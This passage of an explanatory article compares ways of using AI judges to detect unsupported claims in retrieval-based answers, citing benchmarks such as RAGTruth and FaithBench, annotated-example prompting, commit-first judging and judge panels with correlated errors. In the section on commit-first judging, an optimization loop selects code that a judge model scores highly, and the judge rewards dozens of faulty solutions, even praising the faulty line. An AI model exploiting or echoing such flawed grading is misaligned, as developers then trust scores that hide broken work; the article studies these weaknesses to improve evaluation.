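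The newest alternatives are typed decision models, which are general classifiers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them against GPT-6 Sol, a general language model. On 2,675 RAGTruth answers, with the source provided, the two best matched GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy at 1% to 2% of its cost. The last column gives $P_+$, the lenient share of errors in the coin-flip model.

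| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | $P_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The three judges distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones equally well, and differ almost entirely in how lenient they are. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained an unsupported claim, the Decider would catch 34 of them and wrongly flag about 30 supported answers, while GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 and wrongly flag about 274.

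The wording of the question still matters for these models. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that a question specifically about faithfulness raised Jev's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks answers, from 0.788 to 0.880 on RAGTruth. Specific questions made little difference on LLM-AggreFact.

### Showing the judge annotated examples

FaithJudge, which Vectara and university researchers introduced in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, uses annotated examples instead of written rules, which don't specify what counts as unsupported in a particular article. People first label several models' summaries of the same article, marking each unsupported passage and the relevant part of the source. The judge then receives these labelled summaries along with a new summary of that article to assess. The examples show where models tend to go wrong on that article and how strict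 the annotators were.

FaithBench has ten labelled summaries for each of 75 articles, so the researchers could show the judge nine and test it on the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt to 84.0% with the labelled examples. GPT-4o's rose from 65.9% to 79.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B's did not improve. Adding more examples mainly helped judges catch more unfaithful summaries, though it also slightly increased false alarms.

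Those figures leave out the summaries that annotators found hardest to classify. The full results for o3-mini show a large remaining weakness:

| Annotators' label | Summaries the judge flagged |
|---|---|
| Unwanted: contradicted or unsupported | 322 of 396 (81%) |
| Questionable | 38 of 67 (57%) |
| Benign: absent from the article but supported by world knowledge | 34 of 84 (40%) |
| Consistent with the article | 27 of 203 (13%) |

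The judge passed most of the benign summaries, which contain claims like the Liverpool one, even after seeing labelled examples from the same article. Some of the benign labels are doubtful, since annotators often disagreed about these cases. When the researchers counted benign and questionable summaries as unsupported, the judge's balanced accuracy was 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without.

Annotated examples also helped on RAGTruth, by 10 points for descriptions generated from data and by 4 to 5 points for questions and summaries. Their main limitation is that each source needs its own labelled answers, which is practical for a fixed benchmark but not for a product that receives new documents every day.

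Vectara uses FaithJudge for a leaderboard. In the published ranking, from 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of the twelve models listed, with 7.6% of its 511 answers flagged as hallucinated or invalid, and Llama 3.1 8B came last, with 28.4%. Newer models have since overtaken those in the ranking. For the ten models in FaithBench, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 possible pairs differently from the human labels, while the older HHEM leaderboard did so for 16.

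The rates still depend on the judge. Given the same labelled examples, o3-mini flagged 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, and Gemini flagged 31. Gemini was more lenient rather than biased towards its own answers, since it flagged only 29 of o3-mini's.

### Making the judge answer first

A persuasive answer may sway a judge because the judge reads it before working out its own answer. The remedy is to give the judge only the question, have it commit to an answer, and accept the other model's answer only if the two match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites a July 2026 study by C. Zhou in which this cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the judge reasoned step by step after seeing the answer. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation tools. None made the judge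 answer first, and nine used the step-by-step method.

Gozel then tested the remedy on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions per run, and after each batch the two that scored best served as examples for the next. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which solutions were correct.

On a task about merging intervals, the judge in the ordinary set-up gave high scores to 90 faulty solutions in one run and 93 in the other. It had found the faulty line and praised it. When the judge solved the task first, it gave no faulty solution a high score in either run.

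On a task about reading durations, having the judge answer first raised the number of faulty solutions with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted badly formed input, so the judge rewarded solutions with the same fault. In one run, the solutions ended up passing exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's program.

A developer can test for this by having the judge solve a few tasks with known answers. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its success in the main runs may have involved some luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three attempts and gave high scores to only 4 faulty solutions, even in the ordinary set-up. The experiment is small, and none of the tasks involved a source.

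A judge that writes its own answer before grading may answer from memory instead of from the source. Asked where Harrison grew up, it might write "Liverpool" and then accept an answer that matches, when the correct response is that the source doesn't include this information. Answering first also suits short questions better than summaries, because two faithful summaries of an article can cover different points.

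### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The calculation for accuracy $p$ is

$$\Pr(\text{majority right}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A majority vote among three judges works because when one judge makes a mistake, the other two usually outvote it. If each judge is right 80% of the time and all three make the same mistakes, the vote is also right only 80% of the time.

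Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly judges' errors coincide, using a correlation $\rho$ that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Under their model, the three judges in the example would be right 80.5% of the time at $\rho = 0.7$ and 80.0% at $\rho = 0.95$. Even a correlation of 0.7 removes nearly all the benefit of using three judges.

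The measured correlations were about that high. When the researchers sampled the same Qwen3 model repeatedly on a test that required choosing between two answers, $\rho$ was between 0.944 and 0.972, compared with 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Each of these panels was one model voting several times, so the figures do not describe how errors correlate between different models in the same family. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

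Judges with quite different designs can share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three language models on seven benchmarks with human ratings. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

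Some of those errors may come from disputable labels. Where several people had rated an item, most of Jev's confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. Most of the tasks also concerned the quality of essays and dialogue. Still, no panel clearly beat the best single judge, which fits what Liu and colleagues found with a source present. On RAGTruth, a majority vote of the three best decision models was less accurate than the best one alone, because two weaker models could outvote it.

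Consulting a second judge only when the first is unsure worked better, raising balanced accuracy on RAGTruth from 82.7% to 84.6%. That was 1.9 points higher than GPT-6 Sol, at a small fraction of its cost. Liu and colleagues chose how often to consult the second judge using the same answers they tested on, but a check on held-out answers suggested that this inflated the result by at most half a point. The method cannot correct errors that the first judge makes confidently. Changing the voting rule, as in the minority veto, makes a panel stricter but does not make its judges' errors more independent.

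### Whether reasoning models make these designs unnecessary

Longer reasoning helped judges in several of the tests above, including those with swapped references and wrong page numbers, but not in all of them. In the comparison on four sets of summaries, o3-mini with high reasoning was slightly less accurate on average than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. However, o3-mini gained more from annotated examples than GPT-4o did, so reasoning and examples complemented each other for that judge. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the overlap with Jev's confident errors remained at 97.2% when the language models were set to high reasoning effort.

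The RAGTruth comparison by Liu and colleagues is the most recent in which the judge could see the source. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% of the answers with unsupported content, but it also flagged 28.8% of the answers that annotators had judged sound. Some of those may contain real errors that the annotators overlooked. The test does not show how much reasoning helps, because the researchers asked for a verdict without an explanation and the model took only two seconds on average.

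For a judge this strict, reducing false alarms matters more than reducing misses. Kumar and colleagues found two ways to reduce them, though with older judges. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In a separate experiment, stating the requirements an answer had to meet cut them by 3.59 per answer, the largest reduction of any input they tested. Neither measure requires a new model or labelled examples, so a developer can try both before building a panel or training a verifier.
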